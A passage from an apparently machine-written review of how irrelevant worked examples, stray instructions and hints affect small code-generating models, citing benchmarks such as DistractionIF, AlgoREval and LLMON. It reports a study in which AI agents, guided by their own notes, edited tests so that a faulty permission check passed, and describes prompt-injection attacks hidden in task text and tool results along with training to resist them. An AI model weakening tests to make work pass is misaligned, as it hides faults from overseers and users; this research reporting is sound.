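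| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Loss over all tasks, in points | Loss over retried tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6.5 |

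Across these six configurations, higher first-attempt success goes with a smaller loss (correlation 0.96). Verma concludes that the loss depends on a model's ability, not its size or family. As evidence against family, Verma notes that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from different families, have similar success rates and fairly similar losses, while one DeepSeek model's loss is three times the other's.

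Six data points are too few to establish this, as Verma acknowledges, and two of them are the same model at different precisions. Size also predicts the loss quite well, with a correlation of 0.79 between the loss and the logarithm of the parameter count. Without DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which is far weaker than the rest, the correlations are 0.92 for ability and 0.83 for size.

The correlation with ability also arises partly because a model that solves more tasks at the first attempt has fewer left to retry. Its total loss will therefore be smaller even if each failed program does the same harm. On the retried tasks alone, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B lost almost exactly the same amount, although one solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt and the other 60%. The two models of about 7 billion parameters lost the least. The loss on retried tasks has a correlation of 0.59 with ability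 and 0.81 with the logarithm of size.

The results support the conclusion that a failed program harms the output of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more than that of models with about 7 billion. They don't prove that size is the cause, because the difference could come from ability instead. The retried tasks also differ between models, since DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B had to retry four-fifths of the tasks, including many that were easy for the stronger models. All the models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results can't show whether that number is a meaningful limit.

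Larger models can be affected more than small ones. In Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java tests with the minimal prompt, three fixed examples lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 30 points and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version by only 3.

### Weak models can look robust

Comparing models by size is complicated because a model whose accuracy is already near chance has little room to get worse. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) puts short stories before moral choices. One story describes a drunk man bothering someone outside a train station, and one choice is whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run accident. The table shows the average probability that models gave to the moral option when the right choice was clear.

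| Model | No story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 91.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 86.1% |

Shaw and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and sensitivity. The smallest Gemma model seems unaffected, but it was choosing more or less at random between two options. Llama-3.2-3B lost far more than the smaller Llama model, partly because it started with a higher score. Even among the models that started above 95%, losses ranged from about 2 to 30 points, so starting scores don't fully explain the differences. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%, but a single model from another company can't establish a trend.

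Alkiek and colleagues provide a test closer to worked examples. They gave five small models randomly chosen written instructions meant for other questions. These irrelevant instructions lowered mean accuracy slightly, by 2.0 points in medicine and law and by 0.7 in mathematics. However, no large model was given the same test.

### The debate about larger models and misleading examples

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that buggy code in the prompt widened the gap between what Codex could write and what it did write. They expected this gap to persist or grow with more parameters, data and training.

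A public contest later collected tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* describes 11 winning tasks from 99 submissions. Two of them used examples that were correct but misleading:

- In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth making. In all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so judging by the outcome gives the right answer. In the final question, it gives the wrong one.
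- In Repetitive Algebra, many of the worked problems have the same answer as the final question, but the last one before the question has a different answer.

Larger models may do worse on such tasks because they are better at finding patterns in examples, including patterns that don't hold for the question. Kukreja and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that larger models are better at learning arbitrary pairings of inputs and labels from a prompt.

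The result was different in another winning task, Resisting Correction, in which the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Small models usually copied a misspelled word, while larger ones corrected it more often. Knowledge from training can therefore make a large model less likely to copy the prompt, even when it should.

The contest did not establish a simple rule about size. Performance on several tasks improved again in still larger models. The contest also compared models by the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of training text. Its models date from 2023 or earlier.

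### Stray instructions are a different test

Recent evidence that larger models can be easier to distract comes from tests with stray instructions rather than irrelevant examples. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark in which a model has to translate, edit or otherwise process a text. Each text contains three stray instructions that look like leftover notes, such as "Output as JSON". A response passes only if it completes the task, has the right format and follows none of the stray instructions.

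Without a separate reasoning stage, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Reasoning made results worse in models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every token. Reasoning improved results in the three Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token, including the largest.

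To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts better. They compared 131 responses in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed badly with correct responses written by Gemini 3 Pro. For Qwen3-0.6B, the failed responses had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones, compared with 1.30 times for Qwen3-32B. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish less sharply between good and distracted behaviour. However, the larger Qwen3 models may have predicted the failed responses better simply because a similar model wrote them.

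In DistractionIF, a model is correct if it translates the words "Output as JSON" along with the rest of the text instead of obeying them. An unrelated worked example contains no instruction to obey, and the model fails if it carries irrelevant material from the example into its answer. The DistractionIF pass rates therefore can't show whether larger models would copy more names or loops from an unrelated function.

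Size alone does not determine a model's performance on DistractionIF either. After reinforcement learning on 2,000 similar tasks, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt, and from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text were in the same message.

### Why a ten-billion line ages badly

A fixed limit on parameter count soon groups together models with very different abilities. Alkiek and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of parameters an openly released model needs for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model with about 0.9 billion parameters would match a ten-billion-parameter model released a year earlier. In Google's Gemma series, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is competitive with the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. The reported results for Gemma 4 E2B, in the 2-billion class, are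 close to those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Such scores don't measure resistance to distractors, but the made-up-word task shows a similar change. Qwen3-1.7B does far better on that task than Pythia-12B, even though it has only about a seventh as many parameters. Factual knowledge still depends heavily on model size, so small models will keep needing more retrieved material in their prompts, and that material may include distractors.

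There is no evidence that ten billion parameters, a convenient cutoff for "small" models, is a threshold for leakage. Nobody appears to have measured how often names or loops from an unrelated, correct function leak into the output across several sizes of one current model family. Until someone does, developers will learn more from running their own model on the same tasks with and without the example than from its parameter count.

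## Giving hints in words instead of examples

If an example makes the output worse, a developer can delete it, but the model may still need the guidance the example gave. A hint in words can give that guidance without a finished program, so the model has fewer names, lines and loops to copy.

How much can still leak depends on how the hint is worded. The table compares `largest`, the distractor placed before the invented request to count even numbers, with two ways to rewrite it as a hint.

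| Text in the prompt | What could still leak |
|---|---|
| The function `largest` | Its names, its starting value, its comparison, or whole lines |
| "Keep the first number. Go through the list, and whenever you meet a larger number, keep that one instead. Return the number you kept." | The starting value and the comparison |
| "Keep a running result. Go through the list, update the result whenever an item meets the condition, and return it at the end." | The word "result" and the full pass through the list |

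The first rewrite removes the code but still describes the wrong method for this task. A model that follows it too closely could write `if n > count:`, the same harmful leak that the function could cause. The second rewrite keeps only what the two tasks have in common and takes the condition from the request. It could still mislead on other tasks. If the task were to find the first even number in the list, a function that followed this hint would return the last one. For 3, 8, 5, 2, it would return 2 instead of 8.

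Rewriting an example as pseudocode usually removes less of it than describing it in ordinary sentences, because pseudocode still spells out the loops, branches and returns. It omits the syntax of any particular language, but a model can translate an unsuitable loop into Python as easily as a suitable one.

### Hints and snippets for well-known algorithms

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, compared hints with real code. Their benchmark, AlgoREval, has 599 problems that ask for 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. A program passes if it prints exactly the right output for one fixed input. Thirteen open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answered every problem with greedy decoding and three kinds of prompt:

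- the problem alone
- the problem and a hint by GPT-4o-mini, with up to 20 lines of pseudocode, the main data structures, and a note on how time and memory use grow with the input
- the problem and a snippet of up to 80 lines from GitHub that implements the same algorithm in the same language

The third prompt allowed the model to refer to the snippet but required it to write its own solution. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the five small models first.

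| Model | Problem alone | With hint | With snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 25.9% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 37.6% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.9% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 27.7% | 29.7% |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 46.2% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.6% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 59.4% | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13.7% | 12.0% | 8.7% |
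| gpt-oss-20B | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Codestral-22B | 52.6% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.4% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 12.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Average | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |

Neither snippets nor hints raised the average score, and many of the differences amount to one or two problems. Snippets lowered the scores of all five small models, while hints lowered the scores of two and left the other three almost unchanged. Six of the eight larger models scored higher with snippets, although three of those gains were 0.3 points or less. QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-20B, the two strongest models in the table, had the clearest gains.

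This mildly supports giving small models hints instead of code. But two of the five models did better with the snippet than with the hint, and Llama-3.1-8B solved about 22 fewer problems with the hint than with no help. Snippets may also have a larger effect than the table shows, because Maveli and colleagues give two figures for how many problems received one, 599 and 431. If 431 is right, the other 168 prompts were the same as in the first condition, and the average effect of an actual snippet was about 1.4 times the effect in the table.

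The results also depended on difficulty. On 219 problems with a pass rate below 25% without help, hints raised the average score from 12.9% to 15.8% and snippets to 16.9%. Since the overall averages fell, the average score on the other 380 problems must have dropped by nearly three points with either kind of help. Maveli and colleagues conclude that added material helps when a model has learned little about a problem and interferes when it has already learned the algorithm.

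Part of that contrast comes from how they chose the hard problems. Almost any change to a prompt will turn some failures into passes and some passes into failures, and scores on problems that most models failed have more room to rise than to fall. The comparison between hints and snippets doesn't have this flaw because both used the same hard problems, on which snippets scored one point higher.

Maveli and colleagues print two prompts for the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which show what each kind of help can contain. The algorithm pairs members of two groups, and it is fast because each round finds many separate ways to add pairs. The hint's pseudocode uses a simpler, slower method that finds only one way at a time, but the hint gives the faster algorithm's running time. The pseudocode contains two `while` loops, two `for` loops and names such as `Q` and `V`, so a model could copy names and control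 flow from it.

The snippet has more obvious problems. It imports code from another file in its own project, so a model that copied the import would write a program that crashes. It also expects input in a different form than the task requires and breaks off in the middle of a function. Maveli and colleagues did not trace what the models copied in either condition, so we can't tell from the scores whether hints leaked less than snippets.

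### The opening of a larger model's answer

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses "hint" to mean the opening of a larger model's answer. In the main experiment, Llama-3.3-70B began an answer and stopped after a set number of tokens. Llama-3.2-3B then received the question with this opening and wrote a complete answer of its own. The aim was to save money, because providers charge for each token the large model writes.

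On two sets of mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy rose steadily as hints got longer, starting with the shortest hints. On HumanEval and MBPP, hints shorter than about 40% of the large model's answer gave no reliable gain, while longer ones gave large gains. This is probably because programs tend to open with imports, the function's first line and some setup, most of which the small model could have written unaided, while the decisions that make a program correct come later.

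Such a hint belongs to the right task, so copying from it is useful. But it consists of actual lines of code with actual names, and at 40% it already contains much of the finished program. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether hints in words leak less than hints in code.

Dong and colleagues found that the small model needed no hint for 80.6% of the questions in GSM8K. They trained a predictor to decide whether to request a hint and how long it should be. In one version of their system, the small model first answers the question two or three times, and the system considers a hint only if too few answers agree. At its default settings, this version cost 33–65% less than sending every question to the large model.

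### Written instructions matched to the question

Alkiek and colleagues tested hints given entirely in words. They sorted each benchmark's training questions into clusters of similar problems, and GPT-5 wrote one instruction for each cluster, averaging 280 words. Each instruction contains background facts, a procedure, and common mistakes. For a patient with ulcerative colitis and a distended, rigid abdomen, one background fact is that a plain X-ray is the best way to see the suspected complication. The procedure begins with the X-ray, and the common mistakes include starting with a CT scan.

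A search then added the five instructions closest to each question. The table gives the average accuracy of the five small models, which have about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 64.3% | 50.9% | 84.1% |
| Five fixed worked examples | 62.6% | 50.0% | 83.9% |
| Five random instructions | 62.3% | 48.9% | 83.4% |
| Five matched instructions | 74.9% | 54.2% | 86.5% |
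| Question alone, vote over three answers | 66.6% | 51.8% | 87.4% |

Matched instructions helped most in medicine, where Qwen 3.5 2B rose from 51.8% to 67.6%, but they did not help the same model in law. In mathematics, a vote over three unaided answers worked slightly better than the instructions.

The comparison between instructions and worked examples is uneven because the search chose instructions to suit each question, while the five examples were the same every time. Random instructions are a fairer test, and they lowered accuracy slightly more than the examples did in all three subjects. The benefit came from fitting the instruction to the question rather than from using words instead of examples.

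Alkiek and colleagues also tested the three parts separately on questions that the models had answered wrongly. Giving only the background facts corrected about 20% of the medical questions that a model had answered wrongly in all five sampled attempts, whereas voting or longer reasoning each corrected less than 7%. Giving the procedure or the common mistakes helped mainly on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without them.

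A hint that describes only an approach may therefore do little for a model that lacks a fact. In the DevEval tasks, for example, one method had to produce an identifier beginning with `urn:xmpp:caps#`. No general description of the algorithm would have supplied that prefix, but a sentence stating it could have, without any accompanying code.

Retrieved passages can state the right fact too, but the surrounding text may point to a wrong answer. GPT-5 judged the retrieved textbook passages misleading for 22% of the medical questions and the instructions misleading for 9%. This is a reason to keep hints short and specific, although GPT-5 had also written the instructions it was judging.

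None of these experiments tests the remedy directly on code. A direct test would give small models the same programming tasks with four prompts: the task alone, the task with an unrelated function, the task with that function described in words, and the task with a hint written for that task. The unrelated function would contain an unusual name and loop, and the experimenter would check the output for these markers and run the programs against tests. AlgoREval comes closest, but its snippets are relevant to the task, and it measures only whether programs work.

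### When words are not enough

Examples can show a model the required form of an answer when a description fails to. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters on function calling, in which a model reads a request and a list of available functions, then names the right function and its inputs. The answer must be in JSON, a strict text format that other programs can read.

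Every prompt described the format in words. Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B produced valid JSON for 7.3% of the 5,000 requests, and the other four models produced none. Adding the same three examples to every prompt raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's rate of valid JSON to 89.4% and its share of fully correct answers from 4.7% to 46.8%. The other four models stayed at or near zero.

The examples made a large difference to one model and almost none to the rest. When Kavathekar and colleagues read some of the failed responses, they found that models sometimes gave the right answer and then added a new, unrelated request. They suggest constrained decoding, in which software permits only tokens that keep the output in the required format. This could ensure valid JSON without an example in the prompt, but they did not test it.

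The format that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B picked up from the examples was also easily disrupted. When Kavathekar and colleagues added a string of random characters to the request, the model's share of valid answers fell from 89.4% to 72.7%.

*Less Is More* describes a similar case in a word game that runs on a phone. At first, the model had to choose a secret word with a given number of letters, and 30–50% of its early attempts had the wrong length. Adding a concrete example to the prompt (the Portuguese word "estufa" has six letters and would be rejected) worked better than telling the model to count carefully. After this and other changes to the prompt, the error rate fell to about 10–15%.

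These are one developer's observations over five days, and they can't show how much of the improvement came from the example. The example was a single sentence about an answer to avoid, much smaller than a worked solution. The developer eventually replaced the model's word choice with a fixed list, which eliminated the errors.

### Hints that mislead

A hint can also direct a model's attention to the wrong problem. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had eight models list five security weaknesses that might arise in a task, then write the program with that list in the prompt. Each task came from one of three benchmarks and had a target weakness, which an automatic checker looked for in the finished code. The table shows the average change in the share of programs with that weakness, compared with a prompt without the list.

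| Model's own hints | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None named the target weakness | −1.7 points | +3.4 points | −1.0 points |
| One named it and described it accurately | −4.7 points | −14.7 points | −8.6 points |

Irrelevant hints made the code less safe in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The three models under ten billion parameters were not especially prone to this, as it happened in three of their nine combinations.

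The small models struggled to write the hints themselves. Llama-3.2-3B named the target weakness in 188 of the 1,071 SecCodePLT tasks, compared with 765 for GPT-4o. CodeLlama-7B's hints were also often vague, and fewer than half of those that named the right weakness on that benchmark described it accurately. A small model is therefore likely to benefit more from hints written by a stronger model, or by a person who knows the task, than from its own.

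An error in a hint can matter even when the topic is right. In a separate experiment, Maveli and colleagues gave models written descriptions of six less familiar algorithms. With a correct description, gpt-oss-20B wrote working programs 85–92% of the time, even if the prompt gave the algorithm the wrong name. When they replaced one decision rule in the description with a wrong one, the model's success rate fell to 13%, even though the prompt gave the correct name. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 12–22% to 4%. Following the description was reasonable, because it was part of the task, but a developer can't count on a model to correct a wrong rule from memory.

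Even a correct hint can do harm outside the situation it came from. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies the notes that AI agents write for use in later sessions. All the agents ran on large commercial models, so small models may behave differently.

In one experiment, the agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests for correct programs that they could not change. A typical note was an instruction to update any test that conflicted with the program. The agents then received 50 new cases in which the test was right and the program was faulty. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

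In 82.3% of runs with its own notes from earlier sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3.2% with no memory of those sessions and 0.8% with their full transcripts. Here the notes, a summary in words, did far more harm than the transcripts, but transcripts raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 11.0% to 44.7%.

Liang and colleagues explain the danger of such notes with a simple model. Suppose an action is right only in the context c₀, and the note records the action but not the context. An agent that applies the note in every context x will act wrongly with probability P(x ≠ c₀). If the note also records the context and the agent applies it only there, the probability of this error is zero.

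A programming hint can also mislead if it leaves out when it applies. "Return the result after the loop" works when the function has to examine every item, but not when it should stop at the first match. Stating the condition takes only a few words, although Liang and colleagues found that agents sometimes apply a lesson too widely even when its scope is clear.

### Marking the part that counts

Another approach leaves the distractor in the prompt and trains the model to act only on a labelled part of the prompt. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, applied this to two Granite models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In their notation, each instruction and each piece of data has its own block with an identifier. A separate execution block specifies which instruction to carry out and on which data. The model should not act on any instruction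 that the execution block leaves out.

Shbita and colleagues used most of the 4.6 billion training tokens to teach the models the notation through ordinary tasks. To teach the models to ignore distractors, they also created about 133,000 variants of simpler tasks. Each variant had one to three added competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, but the execution block and the correct answer stayed the same. One prompt contained instructions to summarize, count words and translate, but the execution block selected only the counting.

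The main evaluation used attacks in which someone hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to treat as data. The table compares the trained models with versions of the same models that had conventional instruction training.

| Model and training | Attacks in task text that succeeded | Attacks in tool results that succeeded | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, conventional | 100.0% | 99.2% | 66.7 |
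| 3B, LLMON | 0.1% | 5.6% | 66.7 |
| 8B, conventional | 96.3% | 52.8% | 74.2 |
| 8B, LLMON | 0.02% | 3.1% | 72.8 |

The 3B model's scores dropped only slightly, while the 8B model lost 4.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in code. The labels also made prompts 7–15% longer.

Attention patterns changed too. On prompts with distractors, 87% of the attention that layer 28 of the 3B model gave to instructions went to the correct one after LLMON training, compared with 38% in the conventional version. Distractors of either kind received 6% of the attention, compared with 35% in the conventional version. These correlations don't prove that the change in attention caused the resistance to attacks.

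It is unclear whether LLMON would prevent leakage from worked examples, which contain no instruction to obey. Its training prompts include irrelevant data, which is closer to a worked example, but the main results include no test with worked code. LLMON also requires the developer to decide whether the execution block should refer to each example. The developer could delete any example the block doesn't refer to. If the block does refer to an example, the model should use it, but the notation doesn't specify which parts to leave out of the output.

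The evidence that labels work is weaker for ordinary prompts, where a model that hasn't been trained to use them can rely only on their wording. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic tests, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### Choosing what to add to the prompt

For a small model that writes code, the evidence favours the following order:

1. Run a set of tasks with tests and nothing added to the prompt. Where the programs already pass, add nothing, since both hints and snippets tended to lower scores on AlgoREval's easier problems.
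2. If the content is right but the format is wrong, enforce the format with software where possible. Otherwise, try a few examples and check the output for their names and values. Examples rescued only one of the five models that Kavathekar and colleagues tested.
3. If the model lacks a fact, such as the name of a function in the project, state the fact or include the code that contains it.
4. If the model lacks a method, add a hint written for that task by a person or a stronger model. Include the conditions under which the method applies, and use pseudocode only if the model should follow its loops exactly.
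5. If the hint fails on an unfamiliar algorithm, try a working implementation of that same algorithm. Snippets had a small lead over hints on AlgoREval's hard problems.
6. After each change, run the same tasks again, and keep the addition only if more programs pass.
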